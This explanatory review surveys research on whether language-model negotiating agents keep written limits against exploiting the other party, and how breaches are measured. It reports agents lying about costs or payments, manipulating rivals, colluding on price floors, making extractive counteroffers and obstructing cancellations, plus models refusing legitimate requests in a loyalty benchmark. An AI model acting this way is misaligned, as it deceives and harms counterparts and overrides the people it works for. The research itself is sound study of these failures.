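# Do language-model negotiators obey instructions not to exploit the other side?

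## What is being tested: an agent, its principal and the party across the table

A language model is a program that produces text in reply to text. A negotiating agent is a language model that a person or firm uses to bargain, sell or set prices. *Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) lists refunds, bills, deposits and sales among the first jobs that people have given such agents. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), a trial at an AI company's office, agents traded employees' real belongings. Whoever sends out an agent usually wants a good price, but may also want to rule out certain ways of getting it. A car dealer may not want a sale that rests on a false service history, and a landlord may not want to squeeze a tenant who has just lost a job. The obvious remedy is an instructed limit, a written instruction that forbids the agent some way of gaining at the other side's expense. Researchers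 have tested whether agents keep to these limits, mostly in bargaining games and simulated markets and in a few trials with real people.

### Principal, agent and counterpart

Most of the vocabulary comes from the law of agency, the rules about people who act for others. The principal is the person or firm on whose behalf the agent negotiates. The counterpart is the other party to the deal, either a person or another agent. Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, observe that computer science has mostly considered two parties, a user and a program that ought to do what the user wants. Agency law has always dealt with a third, the outsider who does business with the agent.

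An agent owes its legal duties mainly to its principal. Liu tests language models on five of them: loyalty, obedience to the authority the principal has granted, confidentiality, candor and diligence. Only candor, which forbids false factual claims on the principal's behalf, gives the counterpart much protection, and Liu leaves it out of the main score.

An instructed limit still falls under obedience in this scheme. Suppose a principal authorises $100 for a delivery and the agent spends $150. Riedl and Desai explain that under agency law, a human agent who oversteps can owe the principal the extra $50. An agent that breaks an instructed limit has overstepped in the same way, even when the breach brings the principal more money. But nobody can fine a language model, so its principal has to rely on the wording of the instruction and whatever the model's developer trained into it.

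Some developers try to train their models to show regard for the counterpart. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, distinguishes principals from everyone else in a conversation. In one of its examples, Claude negotiates for one person against an agent acting for another. Anthropic wants the model to be honest and considerate toward the other party without representing that party's interests. A model may therefore already have been trained to consider the other side when its principal tells it not to exploit them.

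### How a language model becomes a negotiator

A model on its own has no goods, no budget and no stake in a deal. The experimenter supplies these in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the conversation starts. In *Who Should Know What?* (2026), a study of what bargaining agents should know about each other, the seller's role card has just two sentences, one naming the role and one giving the seller's private cost. The prompt in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) is much longer. It covers the agent's role and objective, a ban on any deal that loses money, a formula for the agent's gain, and advice on tactics such as anchoring, which means opening with an extreme figure so that the haggling starts from there.

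The prompt gives the agent its principal's private figures, but the agent has to guess the other side's. Experimenters often tell the agent to keep its principal's figures secret. The buyer's prompt in *TERMS-Bench* (2026), a test of negotiating skill, forbids the agent to reveal the highest price it would pay.

The two sides then usually take turns. The program that runs the experiment shows the model the full exchange so far, and the model writes its next move. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), which simulates bargaining in a supply chain, each move has a public part and a private part. The public part contains a proposal, acceptance or rejection, with a brief message. The private part, which the buyer never sees, contains the agent's reasoning and its belief about what kind of buyer it faces.

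If a seller writes that 80 might be possible, it is unclear whether that is an offer, so Bergemann and colleagues separate messages from commitments. An agent has different commands for sending a message, making an offer, accepting or rejecting the current offer, and walking away. Acceptance is binding, and the talks end without a deal if nobody has accepted after ten rounds. Liu's design also lets the agent stop and ask its principal, which few others allow. None of the five benchmarks Liu compares it with has this option, so an agent that is unsure what an instruction covers must usually decide for itself.

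### Reservation price, surplus and surplus share

A reservation price is the worst price a party would still accept. Take a seller whose cost is $60 and who will not go lower, and a buyer to whom the item is worth $100 and who will not go higher. Any price between 60 and 100 leaves both better off than no deal. The gap of $40 is the surplus, and the price decides how the two parties divide it. If they agree on $92, the seller gains 92 − 60 = $32 and the buyer gains 100 − 92 = $8. The surplus share is the fraction that one party gets, and here the seller's is

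(92 − 60) / (100 − 60) = 80%,

which leaves the buyer 20%. A price of $80 would have split the surplus evenly. If the buyer's top price had been $50, there would have been no surplus at all, and the right result would have been no deal.

The experimenter can calculate this fraction, having chosen both reservation prices, but the agent usually cannot. *Who Should Know What?* includes a condition in which both sides see both prices, but a seller's agent ordinarily knows the 60 and can only estimate the 100 from the buyer's behavior. An agent told to take no more than half of the gain therefore usually has to estimate how much that is.

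### Hard bargaining and exploitation

The seller who took 80% may have just bargained well. The buyer knew what was on offer, could have refused, and still came out $8 ahead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) defines exploiting someone as taking unfair advantage of them. It is hard to decide what counts as unfair, since a chess player who exploits a gap in the opponent's defence does nothing wrong.

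The share of the surplus each side gets is not enough to determine whether one is exploiting the other. In the encyclopedia's example, a hiker lost in the desert pays $1,000 for a bottle of water. If she values her life at $1 million, the sale creates a surplus of about $1 million, and the seller gets 0.1% of it. Judged by the split alone, the hiker is exploiting the seller, which is absurd.

The usual examples of exploitation by a negotiating agent include lying about quality, charging for work that nobody did, using the counterpart's ignorance or distress, profiting from the counterpart's weaker agent, and fixing prices with rivals. Lying and false billing are the least disputed, because both are ordinary fraud, but people still disagree about how much truth a negotiator owes. The ABA Journal's *Rules Of The Game* describes an American Bar Association ethics committee opinion on lawyers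 who negotiate for clients. Under that opinion, a lawyer may hide the client's bottom line and overstate the strength of the client's position, but may not tell a union that a benefit costs $100 per employee when it costs $20. *Claude's Constitution*, by Askell and Carlsmith, sets a stricter standard for a model, which should basically never lie to or actively deceive anyone, though it may keep things to itself. A seller who would accept $60 but calls $90 the lowest possible price is probably within the lawyers' rule but, on a plain reading, breaks the constitution's.

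It is harder to say when taking advantage of ignorance or distress is unfair. John Locke thought that a corn merchant could fairly charge more in a port near famine, where scarcity had raised the price for everyone. But he thought it unjust to charge the captain of a ship in distress 5,000 pounds for an anchor that normally sold for 100. The philosopher Alan Wertheimer defined the fair price as the one a competitive market would produce with no undue pressure on either side and no gap in information. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds this too strict. Professors make a living from knowing things that their students do not, and someone who has forgotten her lunch may pay more for a sandwich without being wronged. But a drowning swimmer is wronged if she must promise $100,000 to be rescued. Both the strength and the source of the pressure seem to matter.

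A newer worry is that one side may have a more capable agent than the other. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) cite early evidence that more capable assistants get better deals for their users, and warn that the gap could widen inequality. It is an open question whether the stronger side does anything wrong by using a better agent, since people have always been free to hire a better lawyer. Price-fixing differs from all of these because it harms the customers of a whole market. The objection to it goes back at least to Thomas Aquinas, who held that a seller who used a temporary monopoly to charge more than the going price acted unjustly.

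An experiment on obedience does not need to resolve any of this, because the principal sets the limit in writing and the experimenter checks whether the agent keeps to it. A test can therefore show that an agent obeys a badly drawn limit perfectly, but we would learn little from that about whether the counterpart got a fair deal.

### Outcome limits and conduct limits

An outcome limit is an instruction that restricts the terms of the deal, such as a maximum price or a maximum share of the surplus. A conduct limit is an instruction that restricts how the agent bargains, such as a ban on making false claims or using the counterpart's distress. Philosophers draw much the same distinction between substantive unfairness, which concerns the terms of an agreement, and procedural unfairness, which concerns how the parties reached it.

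An agent can obey a limit on the outcome while breaking a limit on its conduct, or the reverse. In the example above, a seller's agent might invent a rival bidder and then settle at $80, an even split. That would satisfy any outcome limit that allowed an even split but break a ban on false claims. Another agent might tell the truth and settle at $98, which would satisfy the ban but could break an outcome limit. A principal who cares about both the price and how the agent negotiates has to set both limits.

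Both sorts of instructed limit differ from the reservation price, which an agent's prompt often states as a hard rule too. A buyer's agent that pays more than its principal's maximum harms its own principal, so obeying that rule also serves the agent's goal. An instructed limit instead protects the counterpart, and breaking it benefits the principal.

### Why obedience is in doubt

A principal who writes "do not exploit the buyer" has nearly always also written "get the best deal you can". If the seller's agent in the example could get $92 but has been told not to go above $80, keeping to the limit costs the principal $12 of a possible $32 gain. The agent therefore cannot fully carry out both instructions.

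AI developers' rules for conflicting instructions do not cover this case very well. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published account of how its models should behave, ranks OpenAI's own rules first, then instructions from the developer who builds a product on the model, then those from the user. A later message supersedes an earlier one of the same rank. Suppose a firm builds a sales agent and forbids it to mislead customers, and a salesperson using it demands more sales. Under this ranking, the firm's limit takes precedence. If the firm itself later sends a message demanding that the agent hit its target by any means, the order of messages may favour the target. When the goal and the limit appear together in one system prompt, neither rule decides between them, and the model has to work out what the principal meant.

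That is often easy. Anyone would read "get the best price you can without lying about the condition" as one order with an exception. It is harder when a long prompt opens with a formula for profit, continues with several paragraphs of bargaining tactics, and mentions fair treatment once near the end. OpenAI also concedes that its deployed models do not yet fully match the document, so even a clear ranking does not guarantee that a model will follow it.

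Bergemann and colleagues argue that the first stage of a model's training rewards fluency and agreeableness, which are poor traits for a negotiator. An agreeable agent might stay under an $80 limit because it concedes too early to reach $80. It would look obedient, but its record would be very little evidence of how a tougher agent would respond to the same instruction.

### Bargaining games and simulated markets

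In a bargaining game, two parties negotiate a single deal over the price of a good or the division of a sum of money. The experimenter sets the reservation prices, often at random, and runs the same game hundreds or thousands of times. Bergemann and colleagues build their games from 2,332 Craigslist and Amazon listings, and in about 35% of cases no price suits both sides. In *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), the buyer and seller each name a price at the same time and send a message with it. They trade at the midpoint once the buyer's bid reaches the seller's ask, and both get nothing if it never does. The counterpart can be another language model or a script. Liu uses a script that concedes by fixed rules, so that every agent meets the same opponent. If the agent reveals its principal's limit, the script offers exactly that and makes no further concessions. The experimenter knows both reservation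 prices and can therefore measure precisely who gained what. But the games are very bare, since the counterpart is usually a few lines of text with a number attached and no one loses real money.

A simulated market runs for longer and has more parties. The agent might manage a small business or sell alongside competitors over many rounds, setting prices, answering customers, ordering stock and sometimes writing to its rivals. Success is measured by total profit at the end, so an agent can gain a little from each of many customers without any one deal standing out. Price-fixing takes at least two sellers, so it can be studied only in this kind of setting. These simulations are small, closed versions of what Tomašev and colleagues call a sandbox economy, a set of linked digital markets in which AI agents trade with one another. The researchers expect real sandbox economies to develop largely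 unplanned and to be open to the human economy, where the customers are people.

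## Writing the limit and counting breaches

Counting breaches of "do not exploit the buyer" requires first deciding what counts as a breach. In the earlier example, a seller whose cost was $60 sold an item for $92 to a buyer who valued it at $100. The seller's principal could have written a more exact instruction.

The principal could cap the seller's share of the surplus at 60%, which makes the highest permitted price $60 + 0.6 × $40 = $84. The agent's price of $92 exceeds that limit by $8, regardless of what either side said. If the principal instead banned false statements, checking for a breach would require the transcript, because an agent could reach $92 by waiting, which the ban allows, or by inventing a rival bidder, which it doesn't.

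A ban on using a hardship the buyer has disclosed is harder still to score. Suppose the item is a second-hand fridge and the buyer mentions that hers broke down this morning. If the agent replies that she has no time to shop around and holds at $92, it has used her trouble against her. If it had already asked for $92 and never refers to the breakdown, it probably has not. But an agent might also stop making concessions because of her message without saying so. An experimenter could detect this by running the negotiation many times with and without the disclosure and checking whether the disclosure raises the price, though this would not show which runs were breaches.

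Researchers have four main ways to check whether an agent broke a limit. They calculate from the final terms, check the agent's claims against records, ask a second language model (a model judge) to classify what the agent did, or read the agent's reasoning. They usually report a breach rate, the share of runs in which the agent broke the limit, though all four methods can miscount breaches.

### Arithmetic on the final terms

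A limit that can be checked by arithmetic leaves the least room for dispute, but someone still has to choose what to measure. *Used Car Salesbots?* subtracts the buyer's gain from the seller's, which gives 32 − 8 = $24 for the sale at $92 and zero for an even split. If the surplus were $400, the same $24 gap would leave the seller with only 53% of it, well within a 60% cap. The same deal can therefore breach a limit set in dollars but meet one set in shares.

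Counting breaches deal by deal is better than relying on averages, which can hide them. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, sellers got an average of 45.9% of the surplus when buyers moved first, which is below the cap, but the standard deviation was 37 percentage points, so many individual deals must have been much more lopsided. Measuring rule-breaking separately from bargaining success, as *TERMS-Bench* does, also helps, because an agent can get a high surplus score partly by breaking the rules.

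Even the price may depend on how a model interprets the messages. In *Deal Me Maybe* (2026), a study of emotion in simulated haggling, one model extracts the price from the seller's message and another classifies the buyer's reply as an acceptance, a rejection or continued haggling. If the second model misclassifies "I could maybe live with 84" as an acceptance, the results will include a deal the buyer never agreed to, even if the arithmetic is correct.

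### A fair share of what?

A cap on the seller's share of the surplus depends on the buyer's reservation price, which the seller's agent usually has to guess. If it guessed $120, the surplus would be $60, and a gain of $32 would be 53% of it, within the 60% cap. The experimenter, who knows the true price is $100, would count a breach. The agent's estimate is better for judging whether it tried to obey, and the true price is better for judging whether the limit protected the buyer. A scorer who uses the agent's estimate has to check that it isn't inflated, because a high enough guess would put any price within the cap.

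The trouble doubles when both sides have agents. Xie (2026), in *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents*, models a seller's agent that must leave the buyer a fixed share of the item's value and a buyer's agent that must obtain a fixed share. (These are shares of the whole value, because the rule ignores the seller's cost.) Each agent applies its rule to its own estimate. If the seller's agent must leave a share η and estimates the value at m<sub>S</sub>, while the buyer's agent requires a share σ and estimates it at m<sub>B</sub>, they can trade only if

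(1 − η) × m<sub>S</sub> ≤ (1 − σ) × m<sub>B</sub>.

Suppose both rules specify 20%, and the seller's agent values the item at $110 while the buyer's agent values it at $100. The seller's agent asks for $88, but the buyer's agent will not go above $80, so there is no deal, even though both principals wrote the same rule and both agents followed it. With equal shares, this happens whenever the seller's estimate is higher than the buyer's. Proof that the seller's agent obeyed its rule would not help, because the disagreement is about what the item is worth. If the seller gives up 30% while the buyer still requires 20%, the seller's estimate can be about 14% higher than the buyer's before trade fails.

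"Equal" is no clearer when there are several things to divide. In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026), agents divide resources they need for different projects. They asked for identical quantities of a resource in 12.5% of rounds. A check for equal division would have passed all of those rounds, but nearly half ended with an allocation that another split could have improved on.

### Claims, records and the vending-machine emails

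To enforce a ban on false statements, the scorer needs something to compare the statements with. Sometimes one number, such as a seller's cost, is enough. In an exchange from *Who Should Know What?*, a seller with a cost of 22.4 rejected an offer of 26 and denied that it would gain from the sale, when it would have gained 3.6. The buyer valued the item at 26.6, so both sides lost a worthwhile deal. A scorer that checked only the final terms would have missed the false claim, because the two sides never reached a deal.

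Li, Acquisti and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*, scored 2,583 emails from 20 runs of Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation by Andon Labs. Typically four agents run competing vending machines at one location for a simulated year. Each starts with $500, pays $2 a day and tries to maximise its own profit. The agents can email each other and trade stock. The researchers call an email misaligned if it contains a false factual claim, manipulation, a threat, or an attempt to coordinate retail prices or otherwise restrict competition for customers.

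The scoring has three stages:

1. A model judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, reads each email with the models' names removed and classifies it under a fixed codebook.
2. A model extracts checkable claims about identity, prices, balances, stock and past actions, and ordinary code compares them with the simulator's log. A materially false claim makes the email misaligned, whatever the judge decided.
3. Another judge reads the agent's reasoning from just before it sent the email, without seeing the email itself, and looks for intent to mislead, manipulate or collude.

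In the codebook, deception involves a demonstrably false claim, while manipulation gains an unfair advantage without one, through pressure, misleading framing or an imbalance of power. In one worked example, an offer of 20 cans of Coke at their cost of $2.30 each is classed as neutral. In another, the sender notices that a competitor's machine is empty and offers 20 cans at $3 each, having paid $1 each. It tells the competitor to take it or leave it, and that there is no other way to restock in time. The urgency and the use of the empty machine make this manipulation. The markup alone would be acceptable, because the codebook allows agents to sell each other stock at any price.

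This is close to the ban on using a buyer's hardship, and it shows how much judgment such a ban requires. The codebook describes the markup as "framed as generous", but that framing is hard to see in a take-it-or-leave-it offer. The email might also be deceptive, since there may be another way to restock despite its claim that there is none, but that claim is not one of the five kinds the code can check.

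Li and colleagues classed 12.6% of the emails as misaligned. About 65% of these contained false claims and about 21% involved collusion. No agent disobeyed its instructions, because the instructions did not mention conduct, so the figure is a baseline for how agents behave when nobody has set a limit. The rate is higher when counted by agent-run, which covers one agent's business in one simulation. Misaligned emails appeared in 59 of the 79 agent-runs, so if a principal had banned all such conduct for the year, the breach rate per agent would have been about 75%.

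The definition matters just as much:

| What counts as misaligned | Share of emails |
|---|---|
| Anything that at least one of three model judges flags | 16.6% |
| The main classification | 12.6% |
| The same, minus false claims whose reasoning showed no confirmed intent | 7.5% |
| Only what all three judges flag | 7.4% |
| The main classification without any false-claim emails | 4.4% |

Whether a limit requires intent makes an especially large difference to the count. A principal who bans false statements will record many more breaches than one who bans lying. Li and colleagues could examine the reasoning behind 131 of the false-claim emails, and their main judge confirmed intent to deceive in none of them. Yet the agents had the means to get many of these facts right, since all 137 false claims about payments came from agents that had already read the payment ledger, 73% of them within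 the previous simulated day. The reasoning also revealed breaches in 69 emails that had passed the other checks, by showing that the agent knew it was misrepresenting something. The judges saw only summaries of the reasoning, so they probably missed more such cases.

Records also have gaps. The simulator logged payments but not transfers of goods between agents, so the code had to infer those transfers from changes in stock and probably missed some false claims. The researchers left out claims about balances because balances changed during the day, and checking the claims against a single logged figure would have marked honest statements as false.

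### What a judge's mistakes do to a rate

One of the researchers labelled 50 emails by hand to check the first-stage judge. The researcher and the judge agreed on 92% of them, but most emails are harmless and easy to agree on. The judge caught only 57% of the emails that the researcher considered misaligned, which the published percentages imply was four out of seven. Judges from two other companies gave the same verdicts on all 50 emails, and so missed the same three, which suggests that agreement between judges is weak evidence that they are right.

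Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, explain how such mistakes distort a rate. Applied to breaches, their formula is

observed rate = true rate × share of breaches caught + (1 − true rate) × share of clean runs wrongly flagged.

Suppose a judge catches 90% of breaches and wrongly flags 10% of clean runs. A true breach rate of 60% will be measured as 58%, but a true rate of 5% will be measured as 14%, because most of the runs are then clean and a tenth of those are wrongly flagged. A very effective instruction would therefore look less effective than it is.

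If the error rates are known, the formula can be solved for the true rate. For the vending-machine emails, this raises the estimated share that are misaligned from 12.6% to 18.7%, with a 95% interval from 6.7% to 55.7%. The interval is wide largely because the hand-labelled sample contained so few misaligned emails. In an example from Lee and colleagues, narrowing the interval to less than ten percentage points takes about 200 hand-labelled cases.

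Comparing two groups of runs is riskier than estimating one rate, because the judge may make different mistakes in each group. Suppose an agent exploits the buyer in 60% of runs whether or not it is instructed not to, but does so more politely with the instruction. A judge that catches 90% of blunt breaches and 50% of polite ones would report a breach rate of 54% without the instruction and 30% with it. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a real case of this when comparing two models' answers to exam questions. The judge was much better at marking one model than the other, and a correction that assumed equal error rates put the wrong model ahead with apparent confidence. The remedy is to hand-label a sample from each group.

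*Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (Li and Shi, 2026) shows how much a result can depend on the choice of judge. Its benchmark tests whether an agent stays loyal to its principal when a counterpart pries or applies pressure. A model judge checks for fabrication, deception, acting against the principal, revealing a private limit and missing an instruction, and any one of these counts as harm. Li and Shi had a second judge score the same conversations. The two judges agreed perfectly on 60 conversations chosen because they were clear-cut, but their agreement was barely better than chance on the output of a small model that Li and Shi had trained to be more loyal. Training cut harmful results from 47.8 to 39.2 out of 108 by the main judge's scores, a statistically significant improvement, but only from 42.6 to 41.4 by the second judge's, a difference that could easily be noise.

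Combining the flags into one harm rate also obscures what kind of harm occurred. GPT-5 had a rate of 71% and Claude Sonnet 19.5%, but the three models with the highest rates, including GPT-5, mostly failed by refusing legitimate requests and seldom leaked secrets. GPT-5's higher rate therefore does not mean that it treated anyone more ruthlessly. The harm is also mainly to the principal. Fabrication and deception matter most to a counterpart, but they were rare, so Li and Shi do not report them separately.

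Their benchmark includes two safeguards that any test of instructed limits could use. It discards runs in which the agent never spoke, so that a technical failure is not counted as good behaviour. It also includes tasks that the agent can fail only by refusing, such as sharing a sourdough recipe with a colleague.

### What did the instruction change?

Suppose an agent is instructed to observe a limit and breaks it in 15% of runs. If it would have done the forbidden thing in 60% of runs without the instruction, the instruction worked well; if in 15%, it had no effect; and if in 5%, it backfired. The breach rate matters to the counterpart in every case, but to measure the instruction's effect, the experimenter also has to run the agent without the limit and score those runs as though the limit applied.

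Pressure calls for the same treatment. It can be anything that makes keeping the limit costly, such as a sales target or a threat to replace the agent. A full comparison has four cells, which this table fills with invented breach rates:

| | No pressure | Pressure |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 60% | 75% |
| Limit | 15% | 50% |

Without pressure, the instruction lowers the breach rate by 45 points and prevents three quarters of the breaches. Under pressure, it lowers the rate by 25 points and prevents a third, so it still does some good even though the breach rate is 50%. With the instruction in place, pressure raises the breach rate by 35 points. But pressure adds 15 points even without the instruction, so only the other 20 reflect a loss in the instruction's effect.

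Real effects can even change direction. *From Helpfulness to Toxic Proactivity* tested what makes agents overstep their bounds, though not in negotiations.

That 2026 study tested the same model in two settings with a prompt that framed its choices in utilitarian terms. The framing cut misbehaviour by 22.9 points when the system immediately blocked forbidden actions, but raised it by 28.4 points when the feedback was milder. Testing only one setting would have led to the wrong advice about the other.

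Reports should also give the number of deals beside each breach rate. Suppose the limit in the invented example is a price cap, and that in 100 runs without it the agent closes 90 deals, 60 of them above the cap. In 100 runs with the limit, it closes only 20 deals, 15 of them above the cap. The breach rate falls from 60% to 15% of runs, but rises from 67% to 75% of completed deals. The rate per run falls only because the agent closes far fewer deals.

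## How agents treat counterparts when no limit is given

A breach rate means little without knowing how the agent behaves when no limit is given, and that behavior varies widely. Some agents take nearly everything they can get, while others give away things they could have sold.

An agent with no limit still has instructions, and their wording matters, so a fair comparison changes only the limit. *Who Should Know What?* tells every agent to maximise its own gains. The seller's prompt in *From Chats to Markets* (Liu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes someone trying to "maximize profit while being reasonable". If that seller holds back, the words "while being reasonable" may be the cause. Adding "do not exploit the buyer" would then measure only the ban's effect beyond that of the existing mild request.

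### Stronger models against weaker ones

Ríos, Manrique and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Rationality*, set six models against each other in three bargaining games. In one, a seller whose cost is 40 haggles with a buyer who values the item at 60. Gemini 2.5 Pro tended to earn more than its opponents in both roles, and GPT-4.1 mini did badly in both. The gap was wider in an ultimatum game, in which one side proposes how to split a sum and both get nothing if they never agree. When Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed splits to GPT-4.1 mini, it kept an average of 83.35 from a pot that is normally 100. Agents on a stronger model also got better prices in Project Deal, which involved real goods.

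Some of this may reflect habit more than skill. Ríos and colleagues also ran 100 games in which a model bargained with a copy of itself and the seller always opened. The final price closely followed the opening price. With both prices measured as positions within the surplus, their rank correlation was 0.78 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 0.91 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Sellers also favoured round opening prices, especially 50, whatever the item had cost them.

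Suppose a buyer values an item at 70, and the seller asks for 50 and gets it. The seller takes 60% of the surplus if the item cost 20, but only 33% if it cost 40, so asking for 50 would break a 50% cap only in the first case. A baseline from runs without a limit is therefore useful only if it uses the same costs and values as the runs with one.

The no-limit baseline also has to come from the same role. Claude 4.5 Sonnet was the second-best seller of the six models but a weak buyer, so testing it as a buyer would have made it look much more restrained than it was.

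### When the agent knows what the other side would pay

*Who Should Know What?* tests how ten recent models negotiate when they don't have to guess the other side's reservation price. Each model bargained with a copy of itself. In one condition, the agents knew only whether a profitable deal existed, and in another they knew both reservation prices exactly.

The researchers score each deal by

4 × seller's surplus share × buyer's surplus share,

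which is 1 for an even split and 0 if one side takes everything. The 80–20 split from the earlier example scores 0.64. With exact figures and up to six messages, Grok 4.7 agents always reached a deal, up from 80% of the time, but the average score of their deals fell from 0.89 to 0.17. A 96–4 split would score about the same. The advantage went to whoever moved first: sellers took 98.7% of the surplus when they opened and 17.4% when the buyer did. Claude Opus 5.5, under the same conditions, averaged 0.92.

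Claude Opus 5.5 was less even-handed in a second game, where two agents swapped resources that they valued differently. The researchers call a counteroffer extractive if it raises the proposer's gain while lowering both the counterpart's gain and the total. They compared agents that knew only how the other side ranked the resources with agents that knew its exact values, in markets where the second agent had more room for extractive offers. Knowing the exact values raised the average number of extractive counteroffers per negotiation from 0.63 to 1.13 for Claude Opus 5.5, and from 0.63 to 1.50 for GPT-6 Sol. With GPT-6 Sol, the second agent's gain rose by 11.1 percentage points of the maximum total gain, and the first agent's fell by 22.5 points.

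But more knowledge does not always lead to worse treatment. When Claude Sonnet 5 and Grok 4.3 knew the exact values, both sides ended up better off because the agents found better swaps.

Greed can also prevent deals. In the study's auctions, three buyers and three sellers each submitted one final price. When the agents knew everyone's exact values, sellers asked for more with every model and buyers offered less with nearly every model, so many worthwhile trades failed. Markets of Claude Opus 5.5 agents achieved 64.1% of the possible gains, down from 94.6%, and those of Grok 4.7 agents achieved 62.1%, down from 97.4%. A count of lopsided deals would miss these losses because it includes only completed trades.

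Looking only at final deals would also miss failed attempts at exploitation. In one swap, GPT-5.1 made a counteroffer that would have raised its own share from 26.7% to 93.3%, and called it "more balanced". The other agent objected, and the two settled on a more even deal.

### Uneven contracts

Liu and colleagues built AgenticPay, a benchmark of 160 tasks in which agents negotiate a whole contract, such as the rent, lease length and utilities for an apartment. Five models each played both buyers and sellers. They nearly always reached an agreement, but at most 8.9% of any model's agreements were both efficient (close to the largest possible total gain) and reasonably even. The evenness standard was lenient, since an efficient deal could pass with a split of about 72–28.

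Most of the contracts behind that figure failed on efficiency, so it is weak evidence of widespread exploitation. On average they produced only 57% to 67% of the value they could have, because the agents missed trades that would have helped both sides. The efficient deals are better evidence of how the agents split the value. Of Claude Sonnet 4.6's agreements, about 21.2% were close to efficient and 8.5% were both close to efficient and even, so roughly three in five of its near-efficient deals were lopsided. For GPT-5.4 the figures were 14.5% and 8.1%, so a little over two in five were lopsided.

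Neither role consistently scored higher. Buyers outscored sellers when both were Gemini 3.1 Pro, and sellers outscored buyers when both were Claude Sonnet 4.6. These results do not show that agents deliberately seek lopsided contracts, though a principal could reasonably want a limit on them.

### Price floors and rental fees

Agents' intent is clearer when they write their plans down. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), researchers had three to eight profit-maximising agents play a Bertrand game, in which sellers of the same product compete on price. All had the same wholesale cost, so in theory they should have undercut each other until the price was close to it. The researchers gave them a private channel, and in the first round one agent told the others that a price war "just burns everyone's margin". By round 3 the agents had explicitly agreed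 on price floors.

When the researchers removed all direct communication, the agents matched each other's prices to the penny through a public listings board. Anthropic counts this as collusion too, but it is weaker evidence because sellers with identical costs would also charge identical prices if they were competing hard. Anthropic does not report how far the prices were above cost.

*Who Keeps the Gains from Personal AI Assistants?* (Huang and Xiao, 2026) examines possible harm to customers who have no AI assistant. Six language-model sellers rent cars to 200 simulated renters. They charge about $70 a day, below their $80 cost, and make up the difference with a fee for returning the car without enough fuel and a fee for an add-on that the contract includes unless the renter cancels it. Half the renters then get an assistant that can cancel the add-on for them. Economic theory predicts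 that sellers will replace the lost fees by raising the daily rate, so that renters without an assistant pay for the other renters' savings. In a simpler simulation without language models, that extra cost was $3.60 a day.

The language-model sellers raised the daily rate by $4.40, but they also cut the fees. Across 30 simulated markets, renters with an assistant saved $8.70 a day. They would have saved $13.70 if the sellers had not adapted. Renters without an assistant paid $0.38 more, which is within the $0.94 margin of error, so the study did not detect an added cost to them.

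These sellers' customers were exceptionally careful, so the results don't show that the sellers were considerate. The customers read the terms on 82.5% of days, while field tracking finds that only 0.1% to 1% of real shoppers open a licence agreement. When Huang and Xiao also tried simple rule-following renters who read nothing, language-model sellers obstructed cancellation at half of the storefronts, compared with about one in eighteen in the main simulation. The estimated burden on unassisted renters was $5.60 a day, but the estimate was too uncertain to rule out zero.

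The choice of seller model also mattered. When the researchers changed only the seller model, the new sellers charged no fees 87% of the time and never obstructed anyone. A baseline measured with one seller model and attentive customers could therefore be far too low for another model or for the public.

### Agents that bargain softly

Some agents fail to profit even from an obvious advantage. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) had a Qwen3 model play both the buyer and the seller of a car. The two sides negotiated ten terms, including price, delivery, colour and warranty, and each side's result was scored from 0 for walking away to 1 for an ideal deal. In one condition, the seller's agent received a ranked list of the buyer's priorities. A good negotiator would have demanded more in return for those terms, but the seller's average score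 fell from 0.45 to 0.40, while the buyer's rose from 0.65 to 0.72.

The seller's agent understood the list of the buyer's priorities and often named them correctly in its reasoning. But it used them to decide what to concede, and it seldom asked for anything in return. When the two sides wanted different options, such as interiors or warranties, the buyer got its choice in 63% to 91% of cases. Sellers who conceded the model or the interior got almost the same price as those who did not. Cosentino and colleagues then required both agents to write down, before every offer, what they would give and what they would ask for. This made the individual offers tidier but the deals no more efficient. When both agents knew each other's priorities, the share of negotiations that ended without a deal rose from 13% to 20%.

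This seller was barely able to use the buyer's preferences against her, so it would probably have complied easily if the principal had forbidden it to do so.

Older models conceded even when it cost them money. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 216 people with GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, both released in 2024, and with Bayesian agents, programs that estimate what other players value from the trades those players accept and refuse. Groups of three traded coloured chips that were worth different amounts to each player. In the version with three colours, groups of GPT-4o agents achieved 62% of the best possible total gain and groups of people 59%. People mostly offered about as many chips as they asked for. The language models often offered more than they asked for, sometimes five for one, and proposed more trades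 that would have left them worse off than people did. The Bayesian agents asked for more than they gave and were often refused, but still did best, with 74% to 80% across the versions of the game.

Qian and colleagues suggest that the models may have learned to concede from training on cooperative conversations, or may have learned to avoid lopsided outcomes. They acknowledge that their experiment cannot separate social norms from limits in reasoning. The distinction matters because greater capability would probably fix a reasoning failure but might leave a norm in place.

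*LLM Rationalis?*, a comparison of human negotiators with four language models, found a third pattern, neither generous nor especially grasping. The people adapted to the situation, but the models opened at one extreme of the range in which a deal was possible and aimed for a fixed point, regardless of how much leverage they had. Such an agent will not press a desperate buyer any harder than a comfortable one. An experimenter who made the buyer more vulnerable would therefore see no extra exploitation, and could easily mistake that for scruples.

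Soft bargaining also earns less, which gives principals a reason to replace soft agents. In the 15,000 negotiations that Bergemann and colleagues ran between five leading models, the most successful model opened far above cost and then came down gradually. A seller who does this can get a high price from a buyer who values the item highly and accepts early, and can still reach a deal with one who holds out. This model got the largest share of the surplus and closed the most deals. A cautious model that conceded quickly got the smallest share and the fewest deals as a buyer.

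### Telling inability from obedience

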